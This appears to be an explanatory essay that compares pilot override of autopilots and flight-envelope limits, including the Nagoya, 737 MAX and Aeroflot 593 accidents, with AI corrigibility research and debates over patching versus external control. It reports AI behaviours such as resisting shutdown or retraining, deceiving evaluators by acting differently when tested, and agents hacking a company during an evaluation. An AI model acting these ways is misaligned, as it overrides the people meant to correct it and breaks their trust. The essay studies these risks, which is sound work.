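# What cockpit automation can and cannot tell us about the corrigibility of advanced AI

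## Pilot authority, corrigibility and the question between them

Cockpit automation is the equipment that controls an airliner's path, speed or engine power while the pilots supervise it. In artificial intelligence research, a system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts by its developers or authorised users to correct, alter or stop it, and does not deceive or obstruct them. Aviation is relevant to corrigibility because it has decades of experience with machines that act on their own but that a person must still be able to overrule. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs, estimates that automation is used for 90 per cent of flight time. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, an audit report that cites this estimate, adds that pilots who usually fly this way can make errors when something unexpected happens or when they have to return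 to manual flying.

### Autopilots, autothrottles and modes

An autopilot steers the aircraft, typically in pitch (nose up or down), roll (banking) and yaw (nose left or right). An autothrottle, or autothrust, controls engine power. Both are feedback controllers, devices that measure the gap between a target and the actual state and act to close it. If the pilot sets a speed of 250 knots and the aircraft slows to 245, the autothrottle adds power until the speed returns to 250. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), a non-binding guide for manufacturers, groups the autopilot, autothrust and flight director under the name "flight guidance system". The flight director displays steering cues for a pilot who is flying by hand.

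A flight guidance system works in modes, each with its own behaviour, such as holding an altitude, following a heading or descending at a fixed rate. Pilots can arm a mode in advance so that it takes over once certain conditions are met. The system may also revert to an earlier or default mode without being asked, because it cannot do what the pilot selected, and the FAA warns that the crew may not expect this. After a mode change, the same control movement can have a different effect, for example during altitude capture, the short phase in which the aircraft levels off at its target height. A pilot who is mistaken about the mode may therefore make a correction that would have worked a few seconds earlier but no longer does.

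### Disengagement and override

Pilots can take back control by disengaging the automation, normally with a button on the control wheel, so that it stops acting on the controls. They can also override it with an input meant to prevail over what it is doing at that moment, such as pulling hard on the control column while the autopilot is still engaged. A collision alert is one likely occasion for an override, because it calls for a fast and forceful manoeuvre.

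The FAA guidance recommends that an autopilot disengage when the force on the controls is consistent with an intention to overpower it, but stay on when somebody bumps the column while getting out of the seat. A threshold of 25 pounds has proved suitable on some aircraft types, and higher forces are acceptable on some aircraft for approach and landing. If the pilot applies less force than the threshold, the autopilot keeps flying. Its automatic trim, which adjusts the tail so that the aircraft holds its pitch without a constant push or pull, could then work against the pilot. When the autopilot disengaged, the aircraft would be badly out of trim and could pitch sharply. The guidance advises manufacturers to prevent this.

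Switching off automation is not always harmless. An autopilot can hold an aircraft level for a long time despite ice on one wing or uneven thrust, without the crew noticing that it is near the limit of its authority. If it then disconnects, the aircraft rolls and the pilots have to take over without warning. The remedy FAA engineers call "bark before bite" is an alert that comes early enough for the crew to get their hands on the controls before the autopilot disconnects.

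### What the US rule requires

The binding text is 14 CFR 25.1329, a regulation for transport-category aeroplanes, the class that includes airliners. As currently worded in the eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, it requires each pilot to have a quick disengagement control for the autopilot on the control wheel and one for the autothrust on the thrust levers. In normal conditions, disengagement may disturb the flight path only slightly, causing a little extra work for the crew or some discomfort in the cabin. In rare conditions or after a fault, the disturbance may be larger and may cause non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The system must show the crew its current mode, including armed modes and automatic changes, and the position of a selector switch is not an acceptable indication. Neither the autopilot nor the autothrust may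 create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force.

The FAA adopted this wording in 2006. The earlier section covered only the autopilot, and the Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) traces the change to a series of accidents and incidents, including the 1994 crash in Nagoya, Japan, in which conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot contributed to 264 deaths. In a milder case in 1996, an MD-11 was descending on autopilot when the captain told the first officer to slow the descent. The aircraft pitched violently, reaching 2.3 times the force of gravity, and four people were hurt. US accident investigators then asked for autopilots that prevent such upsets when a pilot moves the controls. The rule covers new designs and some design changes, so it did not automatically apply to every aircraft already flying.

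One paragraph of the regulation assumes that the pilot begins corrective action within a reasonable time. Another requires the manufacturer to assess what would happen if the automation failed to disengage on command. The FAA guidance lists that failure alongside jammed controls and autopilots that engage by themselves. The regulator treats an autopilot that stays on after the pilot has switched it off as faulty. Engineers handle this fault like any other, by working out its causes and effects and, where the analysis calls for it, adding an independent way to disengage.

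### Hard and soft limits

Computers can still limit what a pilot does after the pilot disengages the autopilot. On fly-by-wire aircraft, computers sit between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces of the wings and tail. Manufacturers use these computers for flight envelope protection, which works to keep the aircraft within the range of speeds, angles and loads where it stays controllable and intact.

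Airbus builds hard limits into its flight controls. In its normal mode, an A350 will not pitch more than 30 degrees up or 15 degrees down, or bank beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick. In its conditions for the A350, the FAA (2014) described a system that stops the pilot from exceeding the aircraft's load limit "inadvertently or intentionally". Some Airbus functions go further and act without a pilot's command. The FAA notes that the throttles on the A321neo XLR advance automatically when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

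These limits depend on working equipment. According to Airbus (2023), they remain after any single system failure but may be lost after certain combinations of failures. However, SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, a reference article based mainly on the A330, lists single faults, such as one in an elevator, that remove some protections. After enough failures, the aircraft enters "direct law", in which the control surfaces follow the stick and no protections remain.

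Boeing's 777 has soft limits. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, explains the design by distinguishing envelope limiting, which prevents a command, from envelope protection, which only deters it. When a pilot banks the 777 past a preset angle, the wheel pushes back, but the pilot can push harder and get the steeper bank. The crew can also disconnect the primary flight computers with a switch, according to SKYbrary.

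Pilots have argued for decades over whether they should be able to override the limits set by flight-envelope protection. In Aviation Today (1999) Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who worked for the Air Line Pilots Association, argued for soft limits, which pilots can override. He thought a pilot about to hit terrain should be able to pull harder than the 2.5 g at which a hard limit may stop the manoeuvre, because overstressing the airframe may damage it but a crash would do more damage. The FAA acknowledged that some pilots count on being able to do this in extreme emergencies. It still found no safety reason to forbid Airbus's hard limits, and suggested that pilots may use full stick more freely when they know that the system will protect the structure. Airbus reports 89 per cent fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generation of aircraft with envelope protection. That figure can't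 settle the argument, since Airbus includes the 777, whose limits pilots can override, and new aircraft differ from old ones in many other ways.

When a hard limit stops a pilot, though, the machine is carrying out a decision that other people made years earlier. Engineers chose the 67 degrees and a regulator accepted it, so the limit is not an example of a machine disobeying people.

### Corrigibility in AI systems

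Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the word its meaning in AI research. Their co-authors were Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set four conditions as a minimum:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
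2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems. Any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

A machine could fail such a test simply by pursuing its goal, without malice or fear of death. An agent that picks whichever actions best serve some goal will usually achieve more of it by continuing to run with that goal than by letting somebody stop it or give it another. Correction therefore counts as a loss by the agent's present standard, even if the agent understands perfectly well that its programmers intended something else. Soares and colleagues limit this concern to capable systems. A simple program is easy to stop. The problem arises when a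 system can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building a successor that has no button.

They also reject leaving the incentive to resist in place and restraining the agent, because a system smarter than its makers might find a way around restraints that had looked solid. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They wanted a system in which the incentive never arises, but neither their analysis nor its formal models of a shutdown button produced one that met all their requirements. In the cockpit, human authority rests instead on the pilot having a button that disconnects the autopilot and enough strength to overpower it.

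Later authors often work with something narrower than the four conditions. Nayebi (2026) starts from the 2015 paper's separate list of requirements for a shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates all four conditions but then considers only stopping on request. Thorstad doubts that existing arguments about shutdown do much to support fears of an AI catastrophe, and also points out that different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances. Pilots would agree with the latter point, because a badly timed disconnection can be dangerous. So would Soares and colleagues, who call defining a safe shutdown a hard problem in its own right.

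### Operator override and developer correction

The first of the four conditions covers altering a system as well as turning it off, and either can happen without the other. An operator's override changes what a machine is doing now, while developer correction changes the machine itself, by redesign, retraining or a software update. The MD-11 crew who intervened in the descent did not change the autopilot's design, which only the manufacturer could do, so the next crew to intervene in the same way could have met the same response. A user who tells an AI system to abandon a task is overriding it, while a company that retrains it to stop taking on such tasks is correcting it.

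Corrigibility covers both a user's ability to override or disengage a system and its developers' ability to correct it. Cockpit rules mostly concern the first, and nearly everything in 14 CFR 25.1329 is about what a pilot can see, switch off or overpower during a flight. Aviation also has plenty of developer correction, but people carry it out on the ground: investigators recommend a change, the regulator amends a standard, and the manufacturer redesigns the part. No rule forbids an autopilot from obstructing its own redesign, because nobody has needed one. Developer correction may matter most for the agent that Soares and colleagues describe, since retraining can replace the agent's goal, while a pause only delays its pursuit.

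The division also affects who counts as the overseer, the person or body entitled to stop or correct a system. The pilot is the overseer in flight, within the limits the manufacturer has built in, and the manufacturer and the regulator take over that role between flights. An AI system is likewise overseen by both users and developers, whose instructions may conflict.

### The question

Some people think experience with autopilots, autothrottles and envelope limits supports conclusions about whether advanced AI will accept correction. They can point to a long record of people overruling machines, and to the occasions when people could not do it in time, from Nagoya to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Sceptics reply that an autopilot differs too much from the AI systems at issue to support such conclusions. Engineers can inspect its design and trace why it did what it did. It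 operates only the control surfaces and engines of one aircraft. It is also not a strategic agent, because it does not predict how the pilot will respond and choose its actions partly on that basis.

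## The view that cockpit accidents already show machines resisting correction

In the thread *What are some good examples of incorrigibility* on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI safety, a user asked for real cases, particularly systems that control the channel through which people are supposed to control them, such as a shutdown button. One participant had searched for about an hour for an AI system that tried to prevent its own modification or shutdown, and had found no clear case at the time. A user called Shmi suggested the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

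Shmi had made the argument in an earlier post. MCAS lowers the nose when the wing meets the air at a dangerously steep angle, which pilots normally do themselves. When the pilots of two 737 MAX aircraft raised the nose again, MCAS did not disengage but kept lowering it. A car's cruise control, by comparison, disengages as soon as the driver presses the brake. Shmi quoted the first condition set by Soares and colleagues, on tolerating correction, and concluded that MCAS had fought its human handlers. Shmi conceded, however, that the condition is about programmers, not pilots, and that MCAS would probably not have fought a software update.

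*Accidental autonomy* (2019), a University of York blog post about MCAS, gives a reason to take the comparison with an agent seriously, though some people would say the software is too simple for that word. Boeing may never have thought of MCAS as an autonomous system, but in effect it was one, because it took decisions without involving the pilots about stalling (the loss of lift when air meets the wing too steeply).

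The case also doesn't depend on one aircraft type. An accident 24 years before the first 737 MAX crash had much the same shape.

### Nagoya, 1994

An airliner's tail has two surfaces that pitch the aircraft up or down. The elevator is a hinged flap that follows the pilot's control column. It sits at the back of the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing that tilts as a whole and normally trims the aircraft. On the Airbus A300 the stabiliser has about three times the elevator's area, so a stabiliser set at the wrong angle can overpower the elevator even when the pilot holds the column all the way forward.

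China Airlines Flight 140, an A300 from Taipei, was approaching Nagoya on the night of 26 April 1994 with the first officer flying by hand. According to the FAA's *China Airlines Flight 140, B1816*, at about 1,000 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sets the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb. The engines added power, and the aircraft levelled off for 15 seconds and ended up above its glide path. The captain noticed and told him to cancel the mode and get back down. While pushing the column forward to do so, the first officer engaged the autopilot, which came on in go-around mode.

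For about the next 30 seconds, he commanded a descent with the elevator while the autopilot commanded a climb with the stabiliser. As he pushed harder, the stabiliser moved from -5.3 degrees to its nose-up limit of about -12.3 degrees. He tried the electric trim switch, which normally relieves the force on the column, but it has no effect on the stabiliser while the autopilot is engaged.

In every mode except landing and go-around, more than 15 kilograms (33 pounds) of force on the column disconnected the A300's autopilot, so his push would have been enough. In those two modes, a pilot could overpower the autopilot's elevator command, but the autopilot kept control of the stabiliser no matter how hard he pushed. Airbus had designed this deliberately. The crew manual described the override as protection against an autopilot that behaved abnormally, but cautioned that the autopilot would respond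 by moving the stabiliser to keep the aircraft on its scheduled path, with a real risk of leaving it out of trim. The design relied on crews not pushing against an engaged autopilot for long. Flight 140's crew could therefore override only the elevator, which was worse than having no override, because the elevator's response hid what the stabiliser was doing.

At about 700 feet the autopilot disengaged, but the stabiliser stayed where the autopilot had left it. The first officer had reduced power to descend, so the aircraft was slowing, and a separate protection against stalling automatically added thrust. On an aircraft with engines under its wings, more thrust raises the nose. The captain took over at about 510 feet, pushed the column fully forward, and was surprised by the resistance. He gave up the landing and called for go-around thrust, which pitched the nose up further. The aircraft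 climbed steeply to about 1,730 feet, reached 53 degrees nose-up, stalled and crashed. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

The FAA's account lists three earlier incidents in which crews pushed against the autopilot of an A300 or its smaller relative, the A310, and the stabiliser moved the other way. In the worst, near Moscow in 1991, the autopilot eventually disengaged with the stabiliser at its nose-up extreme. The aircraft pitched up to about 88 degrees, slowed to 30 knots and stalled, then went through further climbs and dives before the crew recovered it. The crews pushed for different reasons. At Helsinki in 1989 the captain had triggered the go-around levers by accident, while at Moscow the crew had selected go-around on purpose and wanted a gentler climb. These incidents make it hard to blame Nagoya on one first officer's mistake, even though the Japanese investigators focused mainly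 on crew error.

### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward, and near a stall they make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. Boeing added MCAS to restore the heavier feel by tilting the stabiliser nose-down. MCAS acts only in manual flight, when the flaps are up and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, passes a threshold. A pilot who disengages the autopilot to take back control therefore meets one of the conditions for MCAS to act.

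The original software relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft carries two. The FAA (2020), in the review it published when it cleared the 737 MAX to fly again, describes what could follow if that sensor gave a reading that was too high and stayed too high:

1. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. At low speed a single command could reach 2.5 degrees, which takes a little over nine seconds.
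2. The pilot pressed the electric trim switch on the control wheel to bring the nose back up. This overrode MCAS.
3. The pilot let go of the switch, and letting go reset MCAS.
4. Five seconds later MCAS issued another nose-down command, and the cycle could begin again.

Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount, however far it had already moved. If a pilot reversed 1.5 degrees of every 2.5-degree command before releasing the switch, the stabiliser would end up one degree further nose-down each time, or four degrees after four commands. The FAA found that several commands could put the stabiliser too far out of trim for the crew to compensate with the elevator alone.

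The reset is the best evidence for Shmi's view. With the sensor stuck high, MCAS could issue another command only after the pilot made a trim input of any length, so the crews' attempts to correct it set it off again.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

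Crews could stop MCAS with two cutout switches between the pilots, which shut down the stabiliser's electric motor. When the same fault appeared on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, that crew used the switches and landed safely at its destination. The FAA concluded from this that an average crew with no prior awareness of the problem could deal with it. On 7 November 2018 it ordered crews to follow a revised procedure as an interim measure. Four months later the Ethiopian aircraft crashed. The FAA then set a stricter requirement that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safety must not depend on how promptly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

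### What the 2020 redesign changed

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required the redesign. Boeing replaced all the software in the flight control computers. The new MCAS compares the readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches itself off for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on.

MCAS can also act only once each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold. If the pilot trims against it, it pauses. It may resume when the pilot stops trimming, but only to complete the original command, so the total never exceeds 2.5 degrees. A limit on the stabiliser's position ensures that the crew can always control pitch with the column alone, and if MCAS reaches that limit, it shuts down for the rest of the flight. Each flight control computer also checks the other's trim commands and can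 block ones that look wrong.

Boeing also changed what a pilot's trim input does. It used to reset MCAS so that the system could activate again, but now it sets a reference position. When the angle of attack falls again, MCAS returns the stabiliser to that position. MCAS still acts without the pilot's approval and can still resume after a pilot interrupts it, but the pilot now keeps enough control to counteract anything it does.

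Some commenters on the FAA's proposal, including families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight, objected to the basic design of MCAS or wanted it removed. The FAA kept it because the aircraft would not meet the rules on control feel without MCAS or something comparable. The FAA accepted that MCAS switches itself off after a fault because the 737 MAX can fly and land safely without it.

### Both systems against the four conditions

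If we treat the pilot as the programmer, the condition on tolerating correction gives a mixed result. Pilots could switch off both systems. The A300's autopilot could be disconnected, and turning the manual trim wheel would also have ended its control of the stabiliser. The 737's cutout switches worked. Thorstad's narrower test requires a system to stop on request and not try to prevent the request. Both systems pass that test if only a switch or a button counts as a request.

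Thorstad's test, however, allows for requests that pilots make through controls other than a button. On the A300, a push of more than 15 kilograms disconnected the autopilot in every mode but two. Airbus itself therefore treated the push as a request, yet in those two modes the autopilot did not respond to it. Similarly, a 737 MAX pilot who uses the trim switch to raise the nose several times in a row is plainly asking the aircraft to stop lowering it. Shmi's charge therefore holds for override but not for disengagement.

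Neither system violated the condition against attempts to manipulate or deceive overseers, because neither could choose an action for its effect on what a pilot believed. Both did leave crews mistaken about what was happening. At Nagoya, for example, the first officer could feel that the column was heavy but did not know that the stabiliser was the cause.

The requirement that a corrigible agent repair safety measures, or at least report that they have broken, is harder to apply. Neither system disabled a safeguard, but the original MCAS did nothing about a faulty sensor even though a second one was available for comparison. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors existed, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional display. This was an omission by the designers, who had not built the software to notice the fault. The redesign added much of what was missing,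 including the comparison and the warning light.

The last of the four conditions requires an agent to preserve its programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems. MCAS and the A300's autopilot did neither, so the condition doesn't literally apply to them, but its purpose applies rather well. Every uncorrected degree of stabiliser movement used up some of the elevator's power to compensate, and so reduced the pilots' ability to make the next correction. At Nagoya that ability was gone by the time the captain took over. An advocate of Shmi's view would do better to start with this loss of control than with the language of fighting, because it is measurable and doesn't require attributing a motive to the machine.

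Developer correction went differently. The FAA grounded the aircraft and Boeing replaced the software, and nothing in the old code prevented this. MCAS was therefore correctable in the sense that Soares and colleagues applied to the AI systems of 2015, meaning that people who found a bug could stop the system and modify it however they liked. Shmi conceded this but imagined how it might change. Many systems already run security checks on remote updates, and a check that examined the new code's behaviour and rejected it would make a system resist its developers as well as its pilots. Nobody has shown that MCAS had such a check.

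People were responsible for the delay in correcting the A300. In June 1993 Airbus issued a modification that let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet by applying 15 kilograms of force. It would have applied to Flight 140, which was above that height for the full 30 seconds that the first officer and the autopilot worked against each other. Airbus had recommended the modification but not required it, and China Airlines put it off until the computers next needed repair. After the crash, the French and US authorities made a modification compulsory as part of a wider change in the rules on overriding automation.

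A later LessWrong post, *A real life example of an aligned system killing hundreds*, describes the 737 MAX crashes in almost the opposite way. It defines an aligned system as one that genuinely tries to do what people want, and argues that MCAS qualifies. On this account, the software did what its designers intended, and people died because a failed sensor gave it a false reading that the nose was too high. A commenter objected that by this definition a car, or almost any machine with physical power, would also count as an aligned system that kills people. The post accepts a different objection, that the software and its sensors together were not aligned.

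Bad data explains the first nose-down command well, but the later ones also required a rule that the system should start again when the pilot countered it. Boeing wrote that rule, and the FAA listed it as a safety issue separate from the sensor. A system can do what its designers specified and still leave its operator unable to correct it. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigibility for that situation, because in their model the goals that programmers first write down may be flawed, and so nobody should trust them.

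### Aeroflot 593, where the autopilot gave way

Making machines yield more readily would not necessarily prevent accidents. Five weeks before Nagoya, an Airbus A310 crashed after its autopilot yielded. A participant in the LessWrong thread cited this crash as an accident caused by a "corrigibility" feature. It is a useful contrast to MCAS, although the participant was wrong to think that the autopilot simply turned off.

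The official *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308, registration F-OGQS* (1994) records that Aeroflot Flight 593, flying from Moscow to Hong Kong, crashed on 22 March, at night and in good weather. The captain had let his daughter and then his son sit in his seat while he demonstrated the autopilot. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A310-304 F-OGQS, Wednesday 23 March 1994*, the son asked if he could turn the control wheel, then turned it slightly with a force of 8 to 10 kilograms and held it there for a few seconds.

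According to BAAA, an archive of air accidents, the force on the wheel then rose to 12 or 13 kilograms, and a torque limiter disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons, the surfaces on the wings that bank the aircraft. The rest of the autopilot stayed engaged. The aircraft began to roll to the right at 2.5 degrees per second, fast enough to go from level to 45 degrees of bank in 18 seconds. At 45 degrees the autopilot could no longer hold altitude, and the aircraft began to shake. The captain noticed only then, and he told the co-pilot to take control while he tried to get back into his seat. The co-pilot's seat was fully back, so he needed another two or three seconds to reach the wheel. The bank reached 90 degrees, and the aircraft pitched up violently, stalled and entered a spin. All 75 people on board died.

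MiGFlug's *Aeroflot 593* quotes the official investigation's finding that the aircraft had no light or sound to warn the crew that the autopilot had stopped controlling the ailerons, and that the display still showed the mode they had selected earlier. Shmi replied in the thread that Airbus's designers had reasonably assumed pilots would be adequately trained. The designers had made a similar assumption about the A300, that nobody would push against its autopilot for long.

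The autopilot also gave way to someone with no authority to correct it, because a torque limiter measures force regardless of who applies it. BAAA's *Crash of an Airbus A310-308 near Mezhdurechensk* lists the captain's decision to let his son intervene in the flying first among the causes, and adds that the co-pilot was also applying force to the controls. The son and the co-pilot overrode the autopilot together, and neither seems to have intended it.

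Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes the same point about yielding with a mathematical model of an assistant that can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Nayebi proves that an assistant can satisfy the shutdown requirements of Soares and colleagues that apply to a single decision while the person's expected benefit is below zero, and that another can violate at least one of them and still benefit the person on average. So neither corrigibility nor benefit guarantees the other.

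To guarantee that a corrigible assistant does no harm on average, Nayebi adds two assumptions from earlier work by Carey and Everitt. The first, vigilance, is that the person switches the assistant off whenever, given what they can observe, the expected value of *u*ₐ is lower than that of *u*ₒ. The second, caution, is that the expected value of *u*ₒ is at least zero at the outset, so that being off is not itself harmful on average.

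Aeroflot 593 met neither assumption. The crew didn't know about the disconnection, so they could not be vigilant about it, and an airliner at 10,100 metres with nobody controlling its roll is not in a harmless state. The new MCAS comes much closer to meeting both assumptions. It switches itself off when its sensors disagree, a light alerts the crew, and the aircraft remains safe to fly. At Nagoya, disengaging the autopilot early on would probably have saved the aircraft, but by 700 feet the stabiliser was already at its limit.

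The Aeroflot crash shows that we should not expect too much from a machine that gives way to its operator, but it does not justify how the A300's autopilot or MCAS behaved. In the A300 and MCAS accidents, qualified pilots tried to correct the aircraft and could not do it by the means they chose. The automation moved a control surface more powerful than the one the pilots controlled by hand, and its rules kept moving that surface after the pilots opposed it. Neither system wanted to survive or had a plan for dealing with its crew, which shows that a machine can defeat its operator's attempts at correction without wanting anything.

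## Opposed views on making AI safe the way aviation was made safe

After the Nagoya crash and the two 737 MAX crashes, investigators worked out what had gone wrong and the manufacturers changed the aircraft. Some writers expect people to make AI safe the same way, one fault at a time. Their opponents reply that this works in aviation because a faulty aircraft behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, but advanced AI may behave differently when it is being tested.

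### Fixing problems as they appear

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker set out the first view in *AI Alignment is the Default* in July 2026. He was criticising AI 2040, a plan for the world to pause AI development once systems are highly capable and use those systems to research alignment (getting AI to do what people want) before resuming.

He thinks nobody has a grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When metal fatigue in an engine brings an aircraft down, regulators require engine inspections, and crashes from that cause stop. Engineers also test in advance, build in redundancy and monitor for deviations that could become dangerous, so they do not have to wait for a crash. They do not work out how to keep flying saucers from crashing before anyone has invented one. If somebody does, engineers will test it, see how it performs and fix particular problems. He expects AI to go the same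 way.

Decker draws part of his evidence from people who tried theory first. He writes that people on LessWrong in the 2000s correctly saw that an AI might do things its makers did not want, and gave some plausible reasons. But they imagined a self-contained program that was an agent much as a person is, and did not anticipate machine learning, in which developers train a system on data instead of writing out its rules. Decker concludes that people cannot align an AI before its code is written.

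He also expects AI to be aligned mostly through training. Developers already train AI to do what they want, and he sees no categorical difference between teaching a model to write code that solves a problem and teaching it not to kill everyone. He thinks the same techniques make a model more capable and align it. He is more afraid of an AI that obeys people who want to enslave or destroy others.

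A reader replying to Decker's post pointed out that AI 2040 would start its pause only after capable systems exist. Researchers would then be working on real systems, trained with the methods that developers would later use for stronger ones. The flying-saucer objection therefore does not apply to that plan, though it is stronger against anyone who wants a complete theory before building anything. Another reader attributed the disagreement to opposite beliefs about present AI. Decker believes it is aligned and expects a smarter version to be aligned too, while his opponents believe it is not aligned and expect the same of a smarter version.

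### Controls outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept the comparison with aviation in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), though they doubt that training will align AI by default. They regard AI as a tool, like electricity or the internet, that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They accept that alignment training has made language models less harmful, but they want the main defences to be outside the model, where they can work even if the training has failed.

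Many of these defences come from system safety, the engineering discipline that tries to prevent accidents in complex systems. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops a system when it crosses a set threshold. A third defence, the principle of least privilege, comes from computer security and means giving a system access only to what its task requires. The redesigned MCAS has features similar to all three, since it shuts off automatically and has limited control over the stabiliser.

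Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action an AI takes. They expect that person either to approve actions without really checking them or to slow the product down so much that it loses to a less safe competitor.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also use aviation as evidence about how companies behave. In the early 20th century, companies in aviation, mining, meatpacking and other industries competed by cutting safety, which they could do because other people bore the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this competition ends once regulation makes companies bear the consequences themselves, and that regulators have since held AI in aviation to the existing safety standards.

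Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer social media as a counterexample. Investigators can usually trace a transport accident to a faulty product, and the company's reputation suffers at once, but researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms have done. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. If they are right, aviation's method suits only the uses where people can tell that harm has occurred and what caused it.

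Narayanan and Kapoor also consider deceptive alignment, the possibility that a system appears aligned during evaluation and turns harmful once it has gained enough power. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it an engineering problem that developers can work on by testing for deception and examining the system's internals. They expect organisations to give a system consequential work only after it has done less critical work reliably. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they class catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

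Patching has worked even against adversaries who adapt. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) describes how people coped when the internet produced worms and other new kinds of attack. Companies paid people to report flaws, automated their testing and got better at issuing patches, all without anyone restricting access to computers. The change was rough, and for a while 15-year-olds could knock out leading shopping sites and search engines. But those adversaries were people outside the software. Critics of the aviation comparison fear that AI might hide its own flaws from the people patching it, which the software of that period did not do.

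### The A300, from first warnings to a general rule

The A300's autopilot is a good test of the patching view because records cover everything from early warnings to a change in the rules for new airliners.

After the incidents that preceded Nagoya, Airbus found a remedy without needing a theory of accidents. In June 1993 it offered airlines the optional modification in a service bulletin, a notice about a change to an aircraft. The aircraft flying as Flight 140 had not been modified when it crashed ten months later.

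The Japanese investigators, in the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), named twelve factors in the accident. The eleventh was that the aircraft did not have the modification. The twelfth was that Airbus had not classed it as mandatory and that the French authority, which had certified the design, had not promptly ordered airlines to install it. After the crash, the same software went from optional to compulsory within months:

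| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 June 1993 | Airbus recommends the modification |
| 26 April 1994 | Flight 140 crashes |
| 3 May 1994 | Taiwan's aviation authority orders China Airlines to install it promptly |
| 17 August 1994 | The French authority orders airlines to install it within 24 months |
| 7 September 1994 | China Airlines has finished installing it by this date |
| 2 November 1994 | A US order takes effect, allowing 60 days |
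| 13 December 1994 | Airbus reclassifies the modification as mandatory |

China Airlines took about four months to do what it had left undone for ten.

The fix was also incomplete. In a letter of 31 August, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) pointed out that pushing on the column still would not disconnect the autopilot below 400 feet. Airbus thought pilots would need only slight inputs so close to the ground, but the NTSB feared the stabiliser would still have time to run to its limit. It asked the FAA to require an autopilot that disconnects at any height and in any mode, an alert whenever the stabiliser moves, and immediate training for crews.

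The NTSB judged that the crash would probably not have happened if the autopilot had disconnected when the first officer pushed against it, or if an alert had told the crew that the stabiliser was moving. Neither idea was new. Boeing and Douglas autopilots already disconnected in any of several ways when the pilot opposed them, regardless of altitude. The A300's trim already made a sound when the pilot moved it with the switches, but not when the autopilot moved it.

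The NTSB also stated the broader principle that no single failure, omission or slow reaction by a pilot should cause the loss of an aircraft. Decker could fairly say that this is not a theory of why aircraft crash. But it is more than a patch, because engineers can apply it to a design that has never had an accident.

The general rule on overriding autopilots did not come until 2006. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards*, a trade-press report, describes how the Nagoya crash influenced the rule through a team of human-factors specialists that the FAA set up with NASA, European regulators and three universities. Pilots told the team that they often wondered why the automation had done something and what it would do next. The rule responded directly to two NTSB recommendations from later accidents, not to the NTSB's letter about the A300. Those accidents were the MD-11 upset of 1996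 and the 1997 crash of an Embraer turboprop that went out of control in freezing conditions near Monroe, Michigan. In 1999 seven passengers died on a Greek government jet after a fault in its pitch controls, when the pilot pulled on the yoke before disengaging the autopilot.

This history supports the patching view on one important point, since Airbus had a useful fix ready before the Nagoya crash without anyone first solving the general problem of people and automation. But 264 people died from a problem with a known remedy, which shows that finding a fault doesn't always lead promptly to fixing it. Patching also depended on the failure being limited. A crash destroys one aircraft and leaves investigators, regulators and every other crew free to act on what they learn. For patching to work on AI, its worst failures would also have to leave people able to respond this way.

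AI companies have already failed to install known fixes. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reviewed a summer of incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. They concluded that known control methods would have prevented that attack, and admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still think that extra investment in control will do more than extra investment in alignment, but they do not consider control solved, and they want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. Aviation authorities ordered airlines to install the optional fix, whereas liability would make it expensive for AI companies to leave one out.

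### Whether patching would work on a person

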